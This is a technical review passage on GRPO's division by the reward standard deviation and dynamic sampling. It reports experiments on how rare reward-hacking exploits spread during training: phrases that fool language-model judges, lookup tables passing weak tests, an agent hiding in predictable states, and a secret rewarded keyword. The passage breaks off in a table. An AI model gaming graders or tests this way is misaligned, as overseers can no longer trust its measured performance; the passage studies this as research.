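*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for neglecting hard problems, since at a fixed group size it discards most of their groups. At a success rate of 1 percent, a group of 16 has no successes 85 percent of the time and so provides no signal. The remaining groups therefore come mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and when a very hard problem does enter the batch, its group nearly always has only one success. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of rollouts per problem so that hard problems can also provide a signal.

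If a trainer kept resampling the *same* problem until its group was mixed, the effect on rare exploits would be much larger. At an exploit rate of 1 percent and a group size of 16, the problem would contribute an average coefficient of 0.25 each time it came up, instead of 0.037. The simulation by Bay and Yearick appears to work this way, keeping every problem in the batch and resampling any group that isn't mixed. It needed 3.5 times as many rollouts, with the extra ones concentrated on the easiest and hardest problems.

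Results on whether dynamic sampling improves accuracy are mixed. It was the last technique added in DAPO's step-by-step tests, where it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain from any technique in the sequence. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on an arithmetic game and got the best overall results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off. Larger groups made training steadier and improved accuracy in Lian's tests.

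*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further than DAPO by enlarging the advantage of rare correct responses in the groups that dynamic sampling keeps. The method was tested on mathematics with groups of 16, and it does not separately check whether a rewarded response is genuine. On a coding problem with weak tests, a lookup table that was the only response to pass would get the same increase.

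## Measurement and simulation: how often lone successes occur

On real mathematics problems, groups with exactly one success are common but still a minority. In groups of 8, they are most frequent on problems that the model solves one time in eight, where they make up 39 percent of groups. A simulation based on measured success rates suggests that, at this group size, dividing by the standard deviation moves only about 3 percent of the training signal toward the hardest and easiest problems.

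### The chance at each success rate

The chance of exactly one success, $Gp(1-p)^{G-1}$, is highest when $p = 1/G$. For groups of 8, the chances are as follows.

| Success rate | Silent group | Lone success | Lone successes as a share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 97% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 39% | 60% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| 50% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

On a very hard problem, most groups contain no successes, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. But a problem with a 20 percent success rate produces lone successes more often than one with a 5 percent rate. This fits the retest by Yang and colleagues, in which most problems with one success in 8 attempts were not especially hard. They also retested 100 problems with one failure in 8 attempts, and only 33 had fewer than 16 failures in 128 attempts.

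### Success rates on Big-Math

How often lone successes occur in training depends on the mix of problems. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled *Big-Math*, a set of 251,122 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, and had Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, attempt each one 64 times. For 36.5 percent of the problems, fewer than a fifth of the attempts succeeded, and for 28.6 percent, more than four fifths did.

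These counts imply that at most about 20 percent of groups of 8 contain a lone success. That would require every problem to have whichever success rate in its fifth of the scale makes a lone success most likely. If success rates were spread evenly within each fifth, the share would be about 14 percent, or roughly one in five mixed groups. The true share is probably lower, because many success rates are close to zero, where most groups have no successes.

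Bay and Yearick used the recorded success rates of 215,608 Big-Math problems to calculate how many groups would be silent.

| Group size G | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They checked the formula by drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded attempts, which gave 43 percent for groups of 8 and 30 percent for groups of 16.

In 64 attempts per problem, Llama never solved 4.0 percent of the problems and always solved 7.2 percent. Bay and Yearick treat these 11.2 percent as silent at any group size, but 64 attempts can't show that a success rate is exactly zero. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts. Likewise, a problem recorded as never solved could still have an exploit rate of 1 percent.

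The 4.0 percent figure also depends on how Albalak and colleagues chose the problems. For most of their sources, they kept a problem only if Llama-3.1-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-405B reached the reference answer at least once. This filter removed problems with wrong reference answers, but also many that were too hard. A developer who trains on unfiltered problems would see more groups in which every honest attempt fails, and in those groups a single exploit would be the only success.

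Real training runs produce similar rates of silent groups. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with ordinary GRPO on 17,398 mathematics problems from DAPO's dataset, using groups of 8. Over the whole run, 54 percent of groups were silent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47 percent for the 4-billion-parameter one. On logic puzzles, the figures were 63 and 57 percent. These averages include groups late in training that were silent because every attempt succeeded.

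A problem's initial success rate does not determine how many mixed groups it will produce over a run. Ellison and colleagues took the mathematics problems in the lowest third by initial success rate and split them into two halves with the same average rate. One half contained the problems on which a short trial run had made mixed groups more likely. When they trained the smaller model on each half separately, 47 percent of the groups from these problems were mixed, compared with 29 percent from the other half. Success rates recorded before training, like those in Big-Math, cannot show this difference.

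### Why the division matters less in small groups

Bay and Yearick also calculated how much of the total update comes from extreme problems (those with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent). They assumed that gradient differences have equal length, so each problem counts in proportion to its average coefficient. In very large groups, extreme problems contribute 13.9 percent of the total under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO. The contribution from problems with success rates between 40 and 60 percent is 22.8 percent under Dr. GRPO and 17.5 percent under GRPO.

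In their simulation with groups of 8, the share from extreme problems was 14.3 percent under Dr. GRPO and 17.0 percent under GRPO. The division raised the share by less than a fifth, compared with more than three quarters in the large-group calculation. Both figures include very easy problems, where the unusual result is a lone failure.

The average coefficients for a hard problem and an evenly balanced one show where the effect goes.

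| Rule and group size | Coefficient at 5% success | Coefficient at 50% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.218 | 0.500 | 44% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 0.117 | 0.464 | 25% |
| Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | 0.042 | 0.219 | 19% |

In a very large group, a problem with a 5 percent success rate always produces an update, with a coefficient of 0.218. In groups of 8, it produces no update two thirds of the time. To make up for this, the coefficient in the remaining third would have to average 0.65, but it can't exceed 0.5. Most of the groups that do produce an update contain a lone success, with a coefficient of 0.331.

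In groups of 8, attempts at the balanced problem almost never all receive the same reward, so it keeps 93 percent of its large-group coefficient, while the hard problem keeps 54 percent. Under Dr. GRPO, the hard problem's coefficient is 19 percent of the balanced problem's at any group size.

A developer would need much larger groups to get the full effect of the division. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 5 percent success rate needs a group of 69 attempts to reach 95 percent of its large-group coefficient, while one with a 50 percent success rate needs 11.

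### A simulation of 6,000 problems

To see how these differences accumulate during training, Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with a single parameter, its log-odds of success. They drew the initial success rates from Big-Math and ran 150 steps, sampling a group of 8 attempts at each problem per step. The fraction of silent groups followed the formula closely and rose toward 1 as more problems came to be solved on every attempt.

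The quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Since each problem has its own parameter, progress on one never slows progress on another, so the gap reflects only how quickly success rates rise under each method.

Some of that gap may come from step size rather than difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every update, so if both rules used the same learning rate, GRPO took larger steps on all the problems. In real training, Adam would gradually cancel much of this overall difference.

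The simulation also makes the hardest problems easier to learn than they may be in practice. The 4 percent of problems that Llama never solved would make up about a sixth of the hardest quarter. If their success rates had started at exactly zero, they could never have improved, and the quarter's average could not have risen above about 0.84. The average rose higher than that, so they must have started slightly above zero, and with 150 visits each they had many chances to produce a first success.

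A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one can help or harm the others. Learning to solve easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard one before any attempt at it succeeds. The extra emphasis on hard problems might also reduce accuracy elsewhere. A model that learns to return a lookup table on one coding problem might start doing so on others. None of this can happen in the simulation, and Bay and Yearick say the natural next test is a full language-model run.

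With a single parameter, reinforcing a success also always makes future successes on that problem more likely. In a real model, the training step reinforces the text of the successful attempt, which may not help the model solve the problem again.

### Hard and easy problems in a real training run

The squared advantages in any mixed group add up to the same total. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that, by this measure, a problem's difficulty affects only how often it produces a mixed group. A training log can show whether GRPO also scales rewards by a different amount on hard problems.

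Chakma, Sakib and colleagues recorded this information in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) while training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 1,023 problems from MATH. They used groups of 8 attempts and repeated the training five times. They sorted the problems using labels from *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026). Problems are "easy" if their initial success rate is at least 10 percent. Harder problems are "learnable" if their success rate improves steadily, and "unlearnable" if they earn some rewards during training but still end with a success rate below 10 percent.

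| Problem label | Steps with a mixed group, per run | Reward gained per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| Unlearnable | 2.14 | 0.042 |

GRPO multiplies advantages by $1/\sigma$. In mixed groups, this factor averaged 2.84 for unlearnable problems and 2.43 for easy ones. The unlearnable problems got 17 percent more scaling, but the easy problems had about two and a half times as many usable steps.

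The 2.84 figure also reveals how common lone successes were. In groups of 8, $1/\sigma$ is 3.02 for a lone success, 2.31 for two successes and 2 for an even split. An average of 2.84 is possible only if between 74 and 82 percent of the mixed groups on these problems had a lone success. (A lone failure has the same $\sigma$, but should be extremely rare on problems this hard.)

If the gradient differences were equal in length, the easy problems' coefficients over a run would add up to about 2.9 times those of the unlearnable problems. Without the division, the ratio for the same groups would be between 3.2 and 3.6. The division narrows the gap a little, but most of the gap comes from how often each kind of problem produces a mixed group.

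The exact counts depend on the setup. Chakma and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, compared with 5,120 in the original experiments, which probably reduced the number of successes on hard problems. The labels are also unreliable. The original method put problems that earned no reward during a run in a separate group and discarded them, but the model solved 116 of the 218 discarded problems at least once when given 128 more attempts.

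Having fewer usable steps doesn't fully explain why the unlearnable problems improved so slowly. Of the 156 that Chakma and colleagues tracked, 35 had at least as many usable steps as the average learnable problem but still improved slowly.

Chen and colleagues had already tested whether more frequent successes would help. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and trained on 8 of them, always one correct and seven wrong. If no new rollout was correct, they reused an earlier success, and they reused each success at most twice. Every group in the update therefore had a lone success with the largest possible advantage. Learnable problems improved more slowly than under the usual method, and the unlearnable ones did not catch up. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 did not meaningfully raise their rewards either.

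Chakma and colleagues propose an explanation based on shared weights, which the simulation leaves out. The gradients of correct rollouts on unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on other problems did not carry over. They found that part of this difference was a measurement effect, because hard problems have fewer correct rollouts for estimating a gradient. Gradients from easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable problems, but the ratio fell to 1.54 when they averaged the same number of correct rollouts for every problem. The second comparison covered only problems with enough correct rollouts, which excluded many of the hardest.

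Chen and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers, and the grades were much lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region where all coordinates are at least zero. It described the region as a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, multiplied the square's area by one eighth without explanation, and arrived at the correct answer of 32. An answer checker gives this rollout the same full reward as a valid solution.

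## Controlled experiments: changing only the advantage formula

With 0/1 rewards, dropping the division by the standard deviation usually raises or lowers final accuracy by only a few points. When the reward also contains small extra terms, such as a length penalty, whether training works at all can depend on the division.

### A constant weight for every success

Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of a lucky guess earning 3.87, use the name "spurious advantage" for the part of GRPO's signal that comes from guessing. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues propose a replacement called SignBalance. Every success gets an advantage of 1, however many other rollouts succeed, and the failures share an equal and opposite total. With $k$ successes in a group of $G$,

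$$\hat A_{\text{success}} = 1, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = -\frac{k}{G-k}.$$

In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 1, compared with 3.87 under GRPO, and each failure gets −0.07 instead of −0.26. A lone failure among fifteen successes gets −15 instead of −3.87.

The formula amounts to subtracting the group mean and dividing by the fraction of failures. The update then has a coefficient of $k/G$, by the algebra that Bay and Yearick used for GRPO.

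| The trainer divides by | Coefficient, 1 success in 16 | Coefficient, 8 in 16 | Coefficient, 15 in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.242 | 0.5 | 0.242 |
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | 0.059 | 0.25 | 0.059 |
| Failure rate (SignBalance) | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

SignBalance therefore does more than remove the emphasis on rare successes. In large groups its objective is $-\log(1-p)$, which gives the most weight to problems the model already solves almost every time. The published pseudocode also gives every rollout an advantage of 1 when the whole group succeeds, whereas GRPO would get no training signal from that group. Either change could affect the results, regardless of how lucky guesses are weighted.

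### Results on mathematics benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 MATH problems with groups of 16, and changed only how they computed advantages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Average of 8 benchmarks | SAT-Math | AQuA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.02 | 59.38 | 31.89 | 48.40 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 68.75 | 25.98 | 55.60 |
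| GRPO | 34.24 | 65.62 | 29.53 | 56.60 |
| Leave-one-out | 34.75 | 67.19 | 30.71 | 55.80 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 71.88 | 36.22 | 55.40 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 71.88 | 35.43 | 53.60 |

SAT-Math and AQuA are multiple-choice tests. SignBalance beat GRPO by an average of 4.5 points on the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues class as having few possible answers, but by only 0.2 on the four with open answers, and it scored 3 points lower than GRPO on MATH-500. This pattern fits their explanation, since guessing works best when there are few possible answers.

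Two other rows of the table fit this explanation less well. Dr. GRPO also gives lone successes a much smaller advantage and less relative weight, yet its average is level with GRPO's. DAPO still divides by the standard deviation, so a lone lucky guess gets an advantage of 3.87, yet DAPO matches SignBalance on SAT-Math and beats it on AQuA. Reducing the advantage of lone successes was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain.

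The training data also limit how much guessing could have mattered. Wang and colleagues estimate that a random answer of the right type would be correct on about 1.5 percent of the training problems. Their figure of 20.6 percent for sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers is too high, because this method can't score higher than the best single answer, "2", which scores 2.69 percent. The 20.6 percent is presumably the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

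Guessing matters more on problems with small integer answers, and a quarter of the training answers are integers between −10 and 10. If a model guessed uniformly among those 21 numbers, 37 percent of its groups of 16 attempts would contain exactly one correct answer, and GRPO would give that guess the full advantage of 3.87.

It is harder to see how this would teach a model to guess letters on a multiple-choice test. Wang and colleagues show two questions on which the GRPO-trained model worked out the right answer but then picked the wrong letter, while the SignBalance-trained model picked the right one. They suggest that GRPO reinforced a shortcut for choosing letters. But only 0.6 percent of the training answers came from a listed set of options, so training rarely rewarded picking from a list.

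### How much of the gain could be chance

The test sets are small. All the SAT-Math scores in the comparison are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so the 6-point gain over GRPO would amount to four more correct answers. The AQuA scores are consistent with a test of 254 questions and a gain of 15 correct answers, and the scores on AMC, a set of competition problems, are consistent with 83 questions and a gain of 4. Together, these 23 correct answers account for about 90 percent of the improvement in the eight-benchmark average.

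The table happens to include a check on how noisy the scores are. In groups of 16, leave-one-out advantages are exactly 16/15 times Dr. GRPO's, so the two methods should train almost identical models. But their AQuA scores differ by 4.7 points, nearly as much as the 5.9 points between SignBalance and GRPO.

Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and they selected each run's best checkpoint using the same eight benchmarks they report. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a GRPO run, scores on three of the sets with few possible answers had an average standard deviation of 2.7 points. SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO on those sets for hundreds of steps, so its lead probably isn't due to a lucky checkpoint. It could still be due to a lucky run, because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

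With a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of benchmarks, SignBalance averaged 43.8, GRPO 42.8, DAPO 42.6 and Dr. GRPO 42.5. DAPO had come second on the smaller model. SignBalance's lead on both models is some evidence that it helps, but the other results give little support to the idea that large advantages for lucky guesses were the problem.

### Other comparisons with 0/1 rewards

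Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) published an early report of no significant gain from Dr. GRPO in *GPG*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and Dr. GRPO both scored 43.7. Their simplified algorithm, GPG, scored 43.9 without the division and 45.3 with it. That difference comes from AMC23, a 40-question test on which the version with the division got three more answers right. The gains and losses on the other four benchmarks almost cancel.

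Chu and colleagues suspect that the division helped by enlarging the update. Silent groups contribute nothing to the gradient but still count in the batch average, so they shrink it. When they left out the division and instead multiplied the update by the ratio of all groups to mixed groups, the average score rose to 47.8. This correction scales every problem in a batch by the same number, so their relative weights don't change. If the larger update accounts for the improvement, difficulty weighting may have had little to do with why the division helped.

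Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps with groups of 8. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent, compared with 52.6 for the standard run. Hou describes the differences among the formulas as within run-to-run noise. Dr. GRPO here drops the division by response length as well as the division by the standard deviation, so its small lead may not come from dropping the standard deviation.

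| Comparison | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 0.5B model | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B model | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| Chu and colleagues, GPG, 7B model | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| Hou, 1B model | 52.6 | 53.7 |

None of these differences is clearly larger than the noise. In the better-replicated experiments in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, with three runs per method, training with the division scored 2 to 4 points higher. No comparison with 0/1 rewards shows that the division seriously reduces accuracy, but all of them used checkers that compare final answers, which are harder to exploit than weak unit tests.

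The algebra would suggest small effects, because with 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can change the relative weight of two mixed groups of 16 by a factor of at most about 2.

### When failures earn slightly different rewards

This limit does not apply when rewards can take any value. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained small neural networks on two simulated control tasks with continuous rewards. They note that group standard deviations can differ by orders of magnitude in such tasks, so dividing by them can give too much weight to groups that carry little information. In their five-run comparisons, the versions with and without the division still performed almost equally in all but one setting.

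A much larger effect appears in an experiment by Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*. Yu gave a model 1 point for a correct GSM8K answer and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = \text{correct} - \lambda\,\min\!\left(\frac{\text{length in characters}}{512},\,1\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

Under the penalty, any correct answer still earns a higher reward than any wrong one, but dividing by the standard deviation can give a short wrong answer as large an advantage as a lone correct one. Suppose all five rollouts in a group fail, four of them with at least 512 characters and one with only 51. The long failures each get a reward of −0.30, and the short one gets −0.03. With the division, the short failure gets an advantage of 2, the same as a lone correct answer in a group of five. Without it, the short failure gets 0.22, while a lone correct answer of the same length as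 the failures would get 0.80.

DAPO's dynamic sampling should remove such groups, since every rollout in them fails. But in verl, the developer chooses which number the filter uses. If it uses the total reward, the length penalty makes the rewards in an all-fail group differ, so the group stays in the batch. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages".

Yu compared three filters by setting the advantages of the unwanted groups to zero. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 40 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 71.5 percent. Yu then repeated the comparison without the division, and again with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, where the starting accuracy was about 52 percent. The table gives final accuracies.

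| Groups the trainer ignores | 1.5B on GSM8K, GRPO | 1.5B on GSM8K, no division | 7B on MATH, GRPO | 7B on MATH, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| Total rewards all equal | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| All correct or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

In the collapsed runs on GSM8K, the model's responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens, too short for the reasoning it needed. The first column averages four runs per filter, and the other columns come from single runs. The best of the eight collapsed runs in the first column ended at 24.7 percent, so the gain from avoiding collapse is far larger than the variation between runs. The differences among the runs that did not collapse are too small to rank them.

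With the correctness filter (last row), mixed groups kept their full GRPO advantages, including those of lone successes, and training did about as well as without the division. The collapse therefore came from all-fail groups, where the division turned small differences in length into advantages as large as those for correct answers.

Because the size of the penalty cancels in all-fail groups, reducing it to $\lambda = 0.1$ did not help, and the unfiltered run ended at 5.5 percent.

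The result also depends on which behavior the small reward differences favor. The unfiltered run ended at 73.6 percent when Yu favored the longest wrong answers instead of the shortest, and at 74.5 percent when wrong answers lost points for bad formatting. Padding a response or formatting it properly leaves the reasoning intact, while cutting the response to a few tokens removes the reasoning. Yu ran each test only once, for 40 steps, so the results don't show that such rewards are safe in longer training.

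Yu also ran verl's own DAPO trainer, which replaces the groups it discards. When the trainer filtered groups by correctness, it generated extra rollouts in 29 of 40 steps and accuracy reached 76.3 percent. When it filtered by total reward, it never needed extra rollouts, and accuracy fell to 16.0 percent without any warning from the software.

### The same failure in an agent

Yu credits much of the explanation to Wang (2026), *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which is separate from the study on lucky guesses. Wang trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The model earned 10 points for completing a task. At each step it also predicted its next observation, and it earned or lost up to 0.1 points as its predictions became more or less accurate.

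With the division, the success rate fell to 1.0 percent. The model had learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly, where it completed no tasks. Removing only the division raised the success rate to 51.6 percent, about the same as the 49.5 percent that ordinary GRPO reached without the prediction reward. Discarding all-fail groups while keeping the division gave 39.6 percent. Training with the prediction reward collapsed at group sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and also when Wang made that reward ten times smaller.

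Advantages in the all-fail groups reached 5 to 9, which would be impossible if each of the four attempts had only one reward. The software counted every step of every attempt as a separate group member, so a group of four attempts could contain up to 200 rewards, which allows advantages of up to about 14. In agent training, advantages can therefore be much larger than the nominal group size implies.

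### Removing the division from mixed rewards

Removing the division does not always help when rewards have several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GRPO reached 30.2 percent accuracy and produced the correct format 76.3 percent of the time. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3 percent, and the model never produced the correct format. *GDPO* attributes this failure to unstable training.

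In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in the other direction. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer. Their reward was a weighted sum of scores for that match, for correctness and for format. Removing the division raised the average faithfulness score from 0.72 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and uninformative confidence scores 0.5.

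### Larger advantages without more information

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang and colleagues changed the size of the advantage more directly, by padding groups of eight successes with dummy failures. The full results for Qwen3-4B show no steady relation between the advantage and the final score.

| Dummy failures added | Advantage of each of 8 successes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 0 | 38.7 |
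| 1 | 0.33 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.4 |

The untrained model scored 35.8, so training with two of the padded versions lowered its score. With eight dummies, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition was 3.7 percent, compared with 27.4 percent under ordinary GRPO.

The proof that a baseline is harmless also suggests why padding hurts. If nearly all of the model's responses are correct and all get the same positive advantage, their gradients almost cancel on average, so the expected update is close to zero. Each actual update is then mostly sampling noise, which a larger advantage amplifies. This can't fully explain the effect of padding, because padding with three dummies improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

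Yang and colleagues also tried replacing two of the eight successes with real text that counted as wrong. Using the population standard deviation, each of the six remaining successes then gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. In one version, the model wrote two wrong solutions from scratch, and the average score rose to 41.2. In another, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answers of correct solutions, and the average score fell to 33.4.

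The advantages in these two versions are the same, so the gap of almost 8 points must come from the text they are applied to. When only the final answer is wrong, the training step also pushes down the probability of all the correct reasoning before it, because every token shares the rollout's advantage.

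## Training runs in which an exploit could be found

An exploit that starts in a fraction of a percent of a model's responses can spread to about half of them or more within 100 to 200 training steps. It is much less clear whether GRPO's large advantage for a lone success causes this. Of six relevant experiments, only one compares training with and without the division by the standard deviation, and it used continuous rewards instead of pass-or-fail ones.

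### Exposure and the first exploit to spread

Language models that act as verifiers, or judges, sometimes accept answers to mathematics problems that contain no mathematics, for example a stock opening phrase or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of these flaws a model would exploit first. Their predictor is a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits they expect per training step at the start of the run:

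$$\text{exposure} = N \times f \times a.$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts in a step, $f$ is the fraction of the model's responses that follow the pattern, and $a$ is the fraction of problems on which the judge accepts it. The exploit rate is $fa$, and the exposure is $Nfa$. In one run with 256 rollouts a step, the model produced one pattern in 2.13 percent of its responses and the judge accepted it on 61 percent of problems. This pattern had an exposure of 3.3, and it spread. The judge accepted a second pattern on 90 percent of problems, but the model produced it in only 0.59 percent of responses, for an exposure of 1.35.

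Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with 32 problems and 8 rollouts for each. They tracked 14 patterns against seven judges. On its own, the model almost never produced any of the patterns (19 cases in 174,760 responses), so before most runs they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these percentages between runs so that every pattern appeared at each level.

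A pattern counted as having taken hold when its rate of accepted wrong answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns and in none of the 3 without them. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2.

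The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is very unlike any natural dataset. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure favored one pattern while either frequency or acceptance rate favored the other. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs.

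A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether training would lead to an exploit. On the hard problems, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent was easier to fool with these patterns than one with 93.3 percent. Exploits appeared in all three runs with the first judge and in one run with the second.

Each pattern that spread had already received between 234 and 804 rewards, so a single lucky rollout did not decide the outcome. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before onset, as one would expect if an exploit needs a fairly constant number of rewards to spread.

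The rarest patterns did not lead to exploits within 300 steps. In the 24 runs that crossed four judges with two levels of difficulty, none of the 112 chances for a pattern planted at 0.3 percent led to an exploit, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2 percent and 7 of 112 at 4 percent. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. In three of the two-pattern runs, a pattern with a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 took hold, but only after the other pattern had. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes was evidently too small to make up for how seldom the model sampled the rarest patterns. But according to the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the onset times, a pattern with an exposure of 0.2 would take hold at about 1,500 steps, so some of the rarest patterns might have led to exploits in longer runs.

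### Why easy problems resisted

Exploits took hold only on hard problems. The untrained model had solved each problem in the hard set once or twice in eight attempts, and each problem in the easy set five to seven times. An exploit took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns and in none of 12 on easy ones. Twelve pairs of runs shared a judge and a starting model and differed only in the problem set. An exploit took hold only on the hard set in 7 of these pairs, and only on the easy set in none.

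Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the advantage. In the first ten steps, the judges that the patterns could fool accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. At those rates, a rewarded rollout gets an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. (The runs used the sample standard deviation.)

Those figures apply the formula to the average acceptance rate. If every problem had that rate, averaging over the possible mixes of successes and failures in a group of 8 would give about 1.5 and 0.6 instead, which hardly changes the ratio. By the same calculation, a rewarded exploit on a hard problem would be the only success in its group about 19 percent of the time. The true share is probably higher because acceptance rates vary between problems, but the comparison is still more about hard problems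 in general than about lone successes.

Every run divided by the standard deviation, so the experiment cannot show what the division contributed. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, the advantages would have been 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. The ratio of hard-problem to easy-problem advantages would fall only from about 2.6 to about 2.2, so most of the gap comes from subtracting the group mean, which Dr. GRPO also does.

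The sign of the advantage matters as well as its size. The judge rejects an exploit some of the time, and a rejected exploit gets a negative advantage. If the judge accepts the exploit with probability $a$ and the average response with probability $q$, the exploit's average advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Most honest answers to easy problems are right, so $q$ is high and an exploit has to be very convincing to beat the average. The table uses $q = 0.21$ for hard problems and $q = 0.64$ for easy ones, with three acceptance rates from the experiment.

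| Judge accepts the exploit | Hard, GRPO | Easy, GRPO | Hard, no division | Easy, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.22 | −0.71 | 0.09 | −0.34 |
| 61% of the time | 0.98 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| 90% of the time | 1.69 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

An exploit that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time is strongly reinforced on hard problems and slightly discouraged on easy ones, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training on easy problems would therefore give no exploit of this kind to amplify.

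Several other results fit this reading. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 percent of the time, barely above the 26 percent for an average response, and the pattern never grew. In six runs a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the group mean approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only an exploit that is accepted more often can stay above the mean. A score that multiplies $f$ by the average advantage separated successful patterns from unsuccessful ones slightly better than exposure did, mostly because it ranked the patterns on easy problems lower.

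The sign of the advantage can't be the whole explanation, though. One pattern on the easy problems had an exposure of 9.4 and still did not become more common. Patterns planted at the highest dose made up about 4 percent of the model's responses, so an exposure of 9.4 implies that the judge accepted this one around 90 percent of the time, well above average. Its average advantage should have been positive, but only about a third of what it would have been on hard problems. That advantage may also have shrunk during training, as the planted patterns became rarer and honest answers raised the average acceptance rate.

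The two sets also mixed problem sources in different proportions. Among problems from a single source, the judges still accepted far fewer responses on the hard ones (18 to 22 percent, compared with 53 to 59 percent), but Lyu and colleagues did not train on single-source sets. A cleaner test would keep the problems and judges fixed and change only the divisor.

### A secret keyword in the reward

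Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler experiment. Training rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for its writing and for using a particular word that the prompt didn't mention. In one set of runs, the prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest, and the secret word varied from run to run.

| Responses with the word before training | Steps until half of responses had it |
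|---|---|
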